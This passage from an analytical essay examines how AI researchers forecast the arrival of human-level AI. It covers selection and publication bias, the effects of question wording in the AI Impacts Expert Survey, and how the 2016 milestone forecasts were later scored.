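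The 15 failed predictions add little evidence, since they all failed because human-level AI did not exist by 2012. AI Impacts found weak evidence that forecasters tend to predict AI about twenty years ahead, and little evidence that this tendency is a bias.

### Selection bias: who becomes an expert

AI Impacts thought two other biases more plausible. One concerns who enters the field. *Selection bias from optimistic experts* assumes that a person's timeline depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as temperament or views on past technological progress. People who expect quick progress have more reason to make a career in AI, and those who think general intelligence is close have more reason to work on AGI. Experts would then give earlier dates than equally well-informed people chosen at random.

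An invented example shows how large such an effect can be. Suppose 80 people know equally much about AI, and their estimates of the wait are spread evenly from 10 to 90 years, with a median of 50. Only the 40 people with estimates below 50 become AI researchers, so the researchers' median is 30. A journalist who asks only researchers will report a wait 20 years shorter than the whole group's median, even though nobody has changed their mind or reasoned badly.

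The effect shrinks if the filter is weaker. If half of the people with estimates above 50 also join, the field has 60 members and a median of 40. It grows if there is a further filter inside the field. Going back to the strict case, suppose the researchers with estimates below 30 choose to work on AGI:

| Group | Range of estimates | Median wait | Compared with the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
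| AGI researchers | 10–30 years | 20 years | 30 years shorter |
| Other AI researchers | 30–50 years | 40 years | 10 years shorter |
| People outside the field | 50–90 years | 70 years | 20 years longer |
| Everyone | 10–90 years | 50 years | – |

Here the 20-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers combines the biases of both groups, so it doesn't measure either bias alone. People outside the AGI field are also a selected group, and their estimates are too long compared with those of both groups together. In reality, outsiders vastly outnumber AGI researchers, so removing the AGI researchers hardly changes the outsiders' median, and most of the distortion is in the AGI researchers' estimates. AI Impacts makes the same point about its own data.

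Those data show gaps in the expected direction. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. The six futurists had a median of about 2030, and the six people in none of these groups had a median of 2101. Grace (2015) calculated in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap between the two groups of researchers was about five years for their earliest forecasts and at least sixty for their latest.

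AI Impacts used the medians to estimate the selection effect at roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and outsiders. These estimates are upper limits, since other causes may explain part of each gap. For example, the statements span at least 12 years, and AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers made theirs earlier.

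If the effect is real, the median of any collection of predictions depends on whose predictions it includes. AGI researchers made nearly a third of the statements since 2000, far more than their share of the AI field. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those were aimed at AGI researchers.

### Or do the insiders know more?

AI Impacts itself raises the main objection to the selection argument, which is that the people closest to the work may expect AI sooner because they understand it better. AGI researchers may see progress that other AI researchers have heard only a little about and the public has barely heard of. In that case, forecasts would fall in the same order as under selection, with AGI researchers earliest and outsiders latest, but the early dates would be more accurate and correcting for "bias" would make the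 forecast worse.

Grace also points to the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take. AGI researchers are forecasting when their own work will succeed, so they may be too optimistic even if they did not expect AGI early when they entered the field.

Grace tried to separate these explanations by the shape of the forecasts. The planning fallacy might shorten every predicted wait by the same fraction, such as half. Selection would make the AGI researchers' forecasts look like the early part of the other researchers' forecasts. Superior knowledge might produce a narrower band, or rule out certain dates. But these patterns look much alike on a graph, and with so few people they all seemed to fit. She found it hard to imagine that selection played no part, but she could not say how much of the gap it explained.

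*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a more recent review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that selection affects the people who work directly on AGI, and that some of them also have commercial motives for naming early dates. But it advises against dismissing them, because they know most about the next generation of systems and, although they expected too much, have been among the most accurate about recent progress. It suggests that their dates are probably too early, but maybe by only a few years.

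An accurate record on past progress is a better reason to trust insiders than their occupation is, because selection alone would not produce it. But it isn't conclusive, because people who always expect fast progress will look well informed when progress is fast, even if they aren't. To rule this out, we would need to know how the same people did when progress was slow, and the database has too few repeated forecasts to show this.

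A reader therefore can't simply add two decades to an AGI researcher's date, because the right correction depends on what causes the gap. If selection explains the whole gap, most of the correction is justified, but if knowledge explains it, none is. The 29 forecasts behind the figure can't show which explanation is right, and a larger survey would not help much, since it could measure the gap precisely without showing its cause.

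### Publication bias: who speaks up

The second bias that AI Impacts proposed arises after people have formed their opinions. People who expect AI in ten years have an urgent and surprising message, which publishers like, so they have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in a century. AI Impacts notes that the wish to say something surprising could also lead people to publish a few extremely late forecasts, but the other mechanisms it proposes all favour early ones.

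This bias would operate even if everyone in a field had the same knowledge and nobody had chosen a career because of their timeline. It should also be weaker in surveys. People who receive a questionnaire answer by default, usually anonymously, and mostly decide whether to take part before they see the questions. Writing a book takes far more effort and puts the author's name on the claim. (A survey can still be skewed if the people who reply differ from those who don't.)

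AI Impacts therefore estimated the bias by comparing seven sets of survey answers with public statements by similar kinds of people. In three comparisons the survey median lay within the range of the statements. In three others it was 7, 11 and 23 years later, and in one it was 2 years earlier. If the three within the range count as zero, the survey medians were on average between five and six years later. AI Impacts summarized the bias as "less than a decade" and called this a very rough estimate.

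The comparison has several weaknesses. The largest difference, 23 years, is for people outside AI, and the database contains very few of them. Kruel's interviews appear on both sides because they are partly survey and partly public statement. The two kinds of date also differ slightly in meaning. Most of the surveys asked for the year by which AI had a 50% chance of existing, whereas a person who says in public that AI will exist by 2050 may think it will probably exist by 2035. If public statements tend to be late in this way, the true difference is larger than the measured one.

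Other evidence points to a small effect in recent decades. Grace found that public statements made since 2000 had a median of 2042, while surveys from the same period mostly gave medians between 2040 and 2050. The difference seems to have been greater for older forecasts. In *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, Sotala (2013) compared the database with Michie's survey, in which about two-fifths of respondents expected to wait more than 50 years. According to Armstrong, the database contained no forecast from before the 1990s with a wait that long.

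Part of that difference comes from how the database handled sceptics. Armstrong pointed out that in the early decades, people who doubted that AI would come soon often declared it impossible, which left no date to plot. Later doubters seem to have been more willing to say that AI would take a century or two, so their predictions could be plotted. Michie's questionnaire offered "more than 50 years" as an answer, so it recorded cautious researchers whom a search for published dates would have missed.

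## What the surveys of AI researchers say, and how far wording changes it

A survey can reach cautious researchers who are missing from collections of published dates, provided that they reply. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. In the 2023 round, the median dates were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL). The answers about HLMI depended heavily on whether respondents were asked for a year or a probability.

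### Who answered

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues tried to write to everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They contacted around 20,000 people in October 2023, and 2,778 took part, a response rate they put at 15%.

The survey's forecasts would be too early if people who expect AI soon were more likely to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace explains how her team tried to prevent this. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". The team also sent many reminders and paid about 2,000 people $50 each, which should attract researchers with no special interest in the topic. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit because they disliked the questions. Around 15% of the people who looked at the questions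 left without answering any.

The response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys suggesting that about 10% of people reply when more than 20,000 are invited. The results could still be biased if the people who didn't reply think differently, so the team looked up details of many of them. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, though they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely as the average person to reply, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else.

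Correcting for the lower response rate among Asian graduates would therefore make the forecast earlier, but only slightly. If they were half of the people invited and responded at 84% of the average rate, they would be 42% of the respondents. Their forecasts differ by 11 years, so raising their share by the missing 8 percentage points would move the average by less than one year.

AI safety researchers were probably more likely than others to take part. AI Impacts argues that they can't have affected the results much, since only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These checks can't detect differences of opinion between people with similar backgrounds, but they make a large participation bias unlikely.

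Survey results also depend on who is invited. The fourth round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, though its respondents had answered in December 2024. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The team thinks the sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the team draws names from.

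Those researchers may well expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers and found academics more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. The sample was small and the question was about growth, not dates, but the finding suggests that leaving out company staff makes the survey's dates later. The career choices described earlier have the opposite effect, since everyone on the list chose to work in AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field. Nobody has measured both effects, so it isn't clear which is larger.

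### Naming a year or naming a probability

Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 people about HLMI, randomly assigning each person one of two wordings for the whole survey. Respondents given the fixed-probabilities wording estimated how many years it would take until HLMI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Those given the fixed-years wording estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Another 774 answers concerned FAOL, for which the fixed years were 10, 20 and 50.

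Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers. These are the medians:

| Target | Wording | Median answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Fixed-probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years |
| HLMI | Fixed-years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
| FAOL | Fixed-probabilities | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 years, 90% in 100 years |
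| FAOL | Fixed-years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20 years, 10% in 50 years |

If respondents had settled beliefs about HLMI, the two wordings would give matching medians. When the median wait for a 50% chance is 20 years, half of the group thinks HLMI is at least 50% likely within 20 years. A similar group asked for the probability at 20 years should then give a median of 50%. The fixed-years group instead gave a median of 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. With hundreds of people randomly assigned to each version, a difference this large is very unlikely to be luck.

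After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues also found that the predicted wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was twice as long under the fixed-years wording (34 years, or 2057) as under the fixed-probabilities wording (17 years, or 2040). They combined the two to get the published date of 2047. In their preprint, they wrote that they did not know which wording was more accurate and had given both equal weight. Equal weighting is reasonable without better information, but another choice would have moved the published date by up to ten years.

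The fixed-years wording also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, including for events much easier to picture than HLMI. Adamczewski gives the example of machines being able to do a retail salesperson's job. Under the fixed-years wording, the median respondent thought this 50% likely by 2043. Under the fixed-probabilities wording, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier as the year it would be 50% likely.

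Grace and colleagues do not explain the effect. One guess is that people asked for the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely have to imagine that it will become likely, whereas doubters given a list of years can assign each a low probability. Another is that people asked for a number of years tend to choose small, round numbers. The survey can show that wording matters, but not which wording produces more accurate forecasts, because that requires known outcomes. The 2016 forecasts of narrower milestones are the first in the series old enough to help answer that question.

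### Every task or every job

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger still. The combined 2023 forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI within 24 years and of FAOL within 93 years, although the two targets are nearly the same. The difference was more than sixty years in each of the first three rounds. For the fourth, Portfolio reports medians of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, a gap of 56 years.

The two wording effects can also add up. The median respondent given the fixed-probabilities wording thought HLMI 90% likely within 50 years, while the median respondent given the fixed-years wording thought FAOL 10% likely over the same period. A reader who treats HLMI and FAOL as the same event could therefore quote either figure as the view of AI researchers.

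The combined forecasts are strange if taken literally. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether respondents really expected people to have AI that does everything better than they can and then hold off on deploying it for generations, even while the AI does the AI research. More likely, the two questions made people think about different things, and the preprint lists several ways this could have happened.

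Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so respondents who feared a war or a collapse could have given later dates for FAOL. This can explain at most part of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. The median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If disruption alone explained that difference, and always prevented FAOL, respondents would have to think disruption more than 90% likely within 20 years. The same calculation with the average answers, 34.7% and 12.3%, gives about 65%.

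Respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical labour. If so, we would expect them to have named manual jobs when asked, before the FAOL question, for an occupation that would be among the last that machines could fully take over. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Management and the arts came next. Healthcare includes some physical work, but these answers don't suggest that respondents were thinking mainly of manual jobs.

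Some respondents may have misread FAOL as requiring employers to have adopted the machines, which would explain a long delay. Grace and colleagues based this suggestion on trial interviews in which people talked through their answers, but could not say how common the misreading was.

**Thinking about examples first.** People who answered the FAOL question had just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then tried to think of an especially difficult job. The HLMI question had no such exercise immediately before it. People who read "every task" there may have thought of typical tasks, even though a single difficult one is enough to delay HLMI.

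Another result in the survey gives some support to this last explanation. According to the preprint, respondents expected AI to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, but expected HLMI, which covers every task, in 24. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine could be better than all mathematicians and still fail to solve a problem that has defeated them. But they suggest that people don't think through the hardest tasks when asked about all tasks at once. If so, thinking about examples would make the HLMI dates later. It could also make people dwell too much on obstacles, in which case the FAOL dates would be too late.

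Sarma and colleagues mistakenly describe the HLMI of this survey as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The definition that respondents saw is far stricter. The quoted one comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, whose questionnaire appears in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). It would seem to resolve the puzzle, because AI that only had to match typical humans in most professions would naturally arrive long before every job was automated.

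Grace and colleagues also asked a question that may help show which date is closer to the truth. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. At the same pace, an area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another twenty. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, much closer to the HLMI forecast than to the FAOL one. But each answer concerns only one area of AI, and the slowest area could take far longer than the median. Progress could also speed up or slow down.

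The HLMI date is also closer than the FAOL date to other forecasts based on judgement. Grace and colleagues list several with medians from 2039 to 2060, all far earlier than the FAOL date, though the forecasts define advanced AI in different ways. This is weak support for the HLMI date, since people who make such forecasts read one another's work. Nobody knows which of the two questions gets the more accurate answer.

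### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave three numbers. An analyst has to draw a curve for each person and then combine the curves to get a statement such as "50% by 2047". Adamczewski repeated this work for the 2023 round to see how much the published result depended on the analysts' choices. AI Impacts published his report and recommended it, along with its open-source code, in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

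He began with the individual curves. A respondent who gives 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 50 years hasn't given a probability for year 30, so the analyst must estimate the rest of the curve. Complete curves are needed to combine answers about fixed years with answers about fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, a standard curve with two adjustable parameters, which can pass exactly through two of the points but usually misses the third.

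Adamczewski judged that more than 15% of the curves fitted extremely poorly. For example, one respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which raises the odds several hundredfold. One cause was that the method of measuring errors treated a gap of five percentage points as equally serious near 50% and near 99%. He replaced the gamma distribution with a more flexible curve that passes through all three points.

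This hardly changed the combined forecast, because most of the original curves had fitted well enough and the bad ones had little effect on the total.

Combining the curves matters more. Grace and colleagues took the mean, so that the group's probability for 2050 is the average of everyone's probabilities for 2050. Adamczewski took the median. Suppose five people answer as follows:

| | Five people's probabilities | Mean | Median |
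|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 0%, 0%, 5%, 60%, 95% | 32% | 5% |
| By 2150 | 5%, 60%, 95%, 100%, 100% | 72% | 95% |

The mean is higher than the median for 2050 because two people are confident that the event will happen early. It is lower for 2150 because one person still thinks the event is very unlikely. Adamczewski found this pattern for every target he examined. Compared with the mean, the median gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, so it makes the combined forecast look more certain.

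Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would not give a useful estimate, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, against a median of 20. The mean for FAOL was about 784,000 years. Adamczewski also considered averaging the odds, which gives more weight to very high and very low probabilities, but this method doesn't work when people answer 0% or 100%, as many did.

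He chose the median over the mean because it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities. He had no strong reason to prefer it, and rated his confidence that it was an improvement as "very low".

His last change to the calculation was to merge HLMI and FAOL. He treated them as two versions of one question and gave them equal weight, although fewer people had answered about FAOL. The table compares his result with the original method, which he re-ran for each target. (His re-run gives a median of 2110 for FAOL instead of the published 2116.)

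| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 results from averaging respondents' probabilities. If a quarter of respondents give FAOL almost no chance for centuries, the average can't rise much above 75% during that time, however certain everyone else is.

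The merged forecast combines two groups who may have understood their questions differently. If many people misread FAOL as a question about adoption, including their answers makes the forecast of feasibility too late. Adamczewski also found that respondents' FAOL probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, so a middle value doesn't represent either cluster.

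Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues had already combined the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ greatly. Anyone who refuses to combine answers to different wordings would therefore have to reject the 2047 date too. This is a good argument for treating both combinations the same way, but it doesn't show that 2073 is a better forecast than 2047. The equal weights are a choice, and different weights would give another date.

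Adamczewski was much more confident about his choice to show how far the respondents disagreed. Charts of the earlier results had a narrow band around the average that showed only how precisely a large sample had measured it, but readers could easily mistake the band for the range of expert opinion. A band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual forecasts would have covered almost the whole chart. In his merged forecast, the median respondent gives a 20% chance by 2048, but the middle half of respondents range from 1% to 60% for that year, and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

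### Which date gets repeated

Grace and colleagues give both dates in their abstract. When other writers report a date, it is usually the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the preprint, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Of the seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

Seven works are a small sample, and Google Scholar does not list results at random. But if authors had been equally likely to pick either date, the chance of all six single-date works using the HLMI date would be about 1.6%.

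News reports can give the HLMI date more prominence even when they include both dates. *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, an article in the Spanish-language outlet Vive USA, presents 2047 as the year that the researchers' estimates point to and gives 2116 further down. It explains the difference by saying that jobs won't necessarily disappear as soon as machines can outdo people at any task. But FAOL concerns only whether automation is feasible, not whether jobs are lost, so the explanation makes an unexplained inconsistency look like a prediction about the labour market.

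A writer who needs one number may prefer HLMI for innocent reasons. More than twice as many people answered that question, it is closer to the usual idea of AGI, and 2047 may seem more believable than 2116. But someone who reads only that "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" will think researchers expect it sooner than their answers as a whole suggest. The difference is 26 years on Adamczewski's merged figures. This bias toward early dates comes from how the results are reported, so it would exist even if every respondent had forecast perfectly.

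Adamczewski recommends reporting a range, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, instead of a single year. A range would at least make it harder to pick a date to suit an argument.

### Whether respondents hold settled beliefs

The survey's respondents evidently had no definite date in mind for HLMI, because their answers varied with the wording of the question. Adamczewski notes that, strictly speaking, one might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable", since part of the apparent disagreement between experts comes from the questions.

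This is less surprising given that only 7.6% of them said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Many were probably working out an answer for the first time, in a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes. They also seem to have underestimated how much they disagreed with one another. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". But under the fixed-probabilities wording, the middle 70% of answers for when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI ranged from 7 to 50 years.

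Grace and colleagues accept that such large wording effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts, including the averages. Averaging reduces noise, but not bias caused by the question. Surveying 2,778 people therefore gives a precise measure of how researchers answer a particular question, but doesn't make their answer reliable.

The answers still contain some information. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier than those who had studied in North America in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which would be unlikely if people were answering at random. Because the wording stayed almost the same from round to round, a change in the answers can also reflect a real change of opinion, even if neither date is right. But the survey can't support a claim about a particular year. If machines became able to do all human work in 2060, the 2023 forecast for HLMI would be 13 years too early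 and the forecast for FAOL 56 years too late.

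## How the milestone forecasts of 2016 turned out

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI also asked researchers when machines would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a school essay and winning at poker. They expected most of these within about ten years, so their forecasts can now be checked. By early 2023 AI could do about as many of the tasks as they had expected, but their forecasts for text and code were mostly too late, and those for games and robots were mostly too early.

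### Levermore's scoring

Each researcher saw four of the tasks, chosen at random, and estimated when each would be "feasible", which AI Impacts defined as when one of the best-resourced labs could do the task in less than a year if it chose to. Some respondents got the fixed-probabilities wording and the rest got the fixed-years wording. The survey had 352 respondents, so each median comes from about 22 answers at most.

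The only detailed scoring of these forecasts is Patrick Levermore's (2023) blog post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. He used the fixed-probabilities answers because the earliest date in the other wording was still three years away. He counted a task as met if a lab had publicly done it by the time he wrote, in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He compared these results with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey, to allow labs a year to do a task once it became feasible.

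He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. The ten he counted as met were winning at poker, sorting very long lists, writing simple Python code, transcribing speech, grouping unfamiliar images, filming a scene from a new angle, explaining moves in a computer game, and answering three kinds of question. He estimated from the researchers' probabilities that they had expected about nine.

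Levermore then calculated a Brier score. The survey gave him only three points per task (the years for 10%, 50% and 90%), so he rounded down to the last point that had passed. For example, the median respondent gave Python code a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so he treated the forecast for five and a half years as 10%. He rounded anything lower up to 10%. The 32 tasks then contribute as follows:

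- 19 tasks add 0.01 each, because the forecast was 10% and the task was not done, or 90% and it was done.
- 7 tasks add 0.25 each, because the forecast was 50%.
- 6 tasks add 0.81 each, because the forecast was 10% and the task was done.

The sum is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives a score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, but would have had to know in advance that about ten tasks would succeed. The researchers therefore deserve credit for getting the total right, but the score is weaker evidence that they knew which tasks would come first.

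To test this, Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks and got a worse score, 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and the average score over all possible shuffles is 0.27. About one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the researchers' actual forecasts. AI had done four of the eight tasks they thought at least 50% likely by early 2022, and six of the other 24. The researchers probably had some idea of the order in which AI would achieve the tasks, but the sample is too small to establish this.

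### A test for bias

If the researchers' dates had generally been too early, moving them all later should have improved the score. Levermore tried multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5, and separately dividing it by 1.5. Both changes made the score worse, as did multiplying or dividing by 1.2.

His figure for the longer waits is 0.26 in the summary but 0.27 in the main text. The table compares his scores with scores recalculated from his published medians using the rounding rule described above.

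| Predicted waits | Levermore's score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.24 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 | 0.25 |

If chances below 10% count as zero instead of 10%, the score for the longer waits is 0.27, so this is probably the figure he meant. Neither version of the rule reproduces his 0.29. Drawing straight lines between each task's three dates avoids rounding and gives 0.23, 0.22 and 0.25 from top to bottom.

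The researchers' own dates therefore do best under every method, but by a smaller margin than Levermore reported. That margin is also small compared with the effect of a single judgement, since changing the verdict on one task with a 10% forecast moves the score by 0.025. The test is good evidence against a large bias across the whole list, such as every forecast wait being half as long as it should have been, but it can't rule out a small bias.

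The result also doesn't hold for every kind of task. On the ten tasks that involved playing games (seven) or robots (three), making every wait 1.5 times as long improves the recalculated score from 0.11 to 0.03. The forecasts for these tasks were too early, but this doesn't show in the total because it includes the other tasks.

### Text and code against games and robots

Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same forecasts later in 2023 by comparing each median date with the year when AI first did the task. These five milestones show how far apart the errors were:

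| Task | Median date given in 2016 | What happened | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | Done in 2021 | Too late |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2023 | Probably done in 2023 | About right |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | Apparently done in 2025 | Too late |
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2020 | Not done by mid-2023 | Too early |
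| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | About 2022 | Not done by mid-2023 | Too early |

The forecast for the Putnam, a competition for university students, was the worst of the five. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student had scored 90. This is the company's own figure, and the model did not take the exam under the students' conditions. Even so, the forecast of 2051 now looks about 25 years too late. The fixed-years respondents had given the task only a 5% chance of being achieved by 2026.

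The forecast for folding laundry, by contrast, was at least two years too early, even allowing a year for a lab to do a task that was already feasible. The survey required a robot to fold as fast as an ordinary shop worker. In October 2024 the American company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that took clothes out of a dryer and folded them, but more slowly than a person would.

Angry Birds is a video game in which players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. It was the only task that AI still could not do in 2023 even though the median respondent had thought success 90% likely by 2022. No later success seems to be well documented. But the survey asked what a rich lab could do if it chose to, and few such labs had much reason to try, so the forecast may have been less wrong than it looks.

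The same problem affects other tasks of little commercial value, such as assembling any Lego set. Companies spent heavily on systems that write and code, so the time between "feasible" and "done" was probably short for those tasks. Some of the difference between fields could therefore reflect where labs spent their money. This is a poor explanation for the error in the laundry forecast, because a robot that folds clothes as fast as a person would be worth a lot of money.

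Alexander wrote that six of the forecasts were too early and six too late, and saw no consistent bias. His table does show six tasks that were achieved well before their median forecast dates. But it seems to show eight that were achieved after those dates or were overdue, or seven if one ignores a task that was only half a year late.

This count also depends on when he made it. All six tasks that came early had a median date of 2026. By 2023, a task with that date could have come early but couldn't yet be late. Of the 11 tasks with median dates up to 2023, none came early. Poker and the school essay were on time, three more were up to a year late, and the other six had not arrived. A fair count won't be possible until most of the dates have passed.

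### How much depends on the judge

It was often debatable whether AI had met the 2016 milestones. Levermore first gave the researchers a score of 0.19, then changed his verdicts on two tasks after comments from readers, which raised the score to 0.21. He decided that AI had not beaten the best players of the strategy game StarCraft 2, and that it could explain its moves in games.

The school essay caused the longest dispute. Levermore judged that AI had not met this milestone by February 2023, because he could find no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had received high marks. One history teacher had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or lower. Another had given a ChatGPT essay 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark. Levermore thought GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March, probably met the standard, but he left his verdict unchanged because the release came after his cut-off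 date.

If the essay milestone counts as met, the researchers' score worsens to 0.24, even though their median date of 2023 was almost exactly right. The score worsens because the rounding rule turns their forecast for early 2022 into 10%, whereas a straight line between their dates would give 38%.

Whether AI had met the Python milestone is also disputable. Under AI Impacts' published wording, the system would be given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Language models had seen a great deal of human code during training, including programs that sort lists. If that disqualifies them, AI had met only nine milestones, and the score improves to 0.19. Plausible judgments on these two tasks alone give scores from 0.19 to 0.24.

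Levermore called the work a quick blog post and thought it should make sceptics trust the researchers' timelines only slightly more, which seems right.

### The 2022 respondents missed what AI could already do

Grace's team repeated the questions in the summer of 2022. They kept every task on the list, whether or not AI had already done it. About 740 researchers answered, of whom only 45 had also taken part in 2016. Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened by 2023:

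| Task | Year done | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group unfamiliar images into classes | 2021 | 2020–21 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python code | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Answer easily googled factual questions | 2022 | 2021 | 2026–27 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
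| Explain moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |

The first three milestones had happened before the survey. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series champion, yet the median respondent thought AI would need another five years.

Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about things AI could already do, and so interpreted the questions as asking for something harder. Alexander tested this explanation with five tasks that, according to the judges he relied on, ChatGPT was the first to do. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months after the survey closed, so AI could not already do these tasks when respondents answered. Their median forecasts for the five tasks were four, five, five, nine and ten years.

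Alexander counted nine tasks that came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none that came later. The errors could only go in this direction, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median date on the 2022 list was 2024. Their size is more informative, because for eight of the nine tasks, the respondents had given less than a 10% chance that AI would succeed so soon. If their probabilities had been right, only about three of the 32 tasks should ever have come that early. The true count may be higher than nine, because Alexander's first table also marks speech transcription and filming a scene from a new angle as done, while his 2022 table does not.

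He suspects that the good results of 2016 were partly luck. He thinks many respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable (a few years for an easy task, five to ten for a medium one and about fifty for a hard one) rather than estimate a date from what they know about the technology. If people always say "six years" and the task is done in 2023, the forecasts made in 2016 will be only a year too early, while those made in 2022 will be five years too late.

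He checked this by comparing the dates in the two surveys, which were six years apart. The median change was three years. It would have been zero if respondents had kept to the same dates, and six years if they had kept predicting the same number of years until each milestone. Grace and colleagues also found that the later surveys gave later dates than the 2016 results for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared.

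This is a serious objection to taking the 2016 score as proof of expertise. The two groups came from similar conferences and answered nearly identical questions, yet one of them was wrong about the state of AI at the time. The 2022 respondents also predicted the order in which AI would master the tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between their order and the real one.

But "luck" doesn't explain everything. The 2022 respondents moved the Putnam forecast from 2051 to 2027, which was a large improvement, so they had noticed some real progress. Many may not have followed work outside their own specialty, since an expert on computer vision has no reason to know about poker programs. They would then be poor judges of a random task but still useful in their own area. The survey can't test this because it assigned tasks at random.

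Whatever the cause, these mistaken forecasts were all too late, which counts against the idea that AI researchers always expect things too soon. Their forecasts changed somewhat after ChatGPT was released. According to Grace and colleagues, researchers in 2023 gave earlier dates than in 2022 for 21 of the 32 tasks and later dates for 11, but the average change was only one year.

### The ten-year forecasts came due in 2026

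The fixed-years respondents' ten-year answers came due in mid-2026, but no one seems to have published a full scoring of them. Levermore wrote in 2023 that he would probably update his scoring in a year, but no update seems to have appeared.

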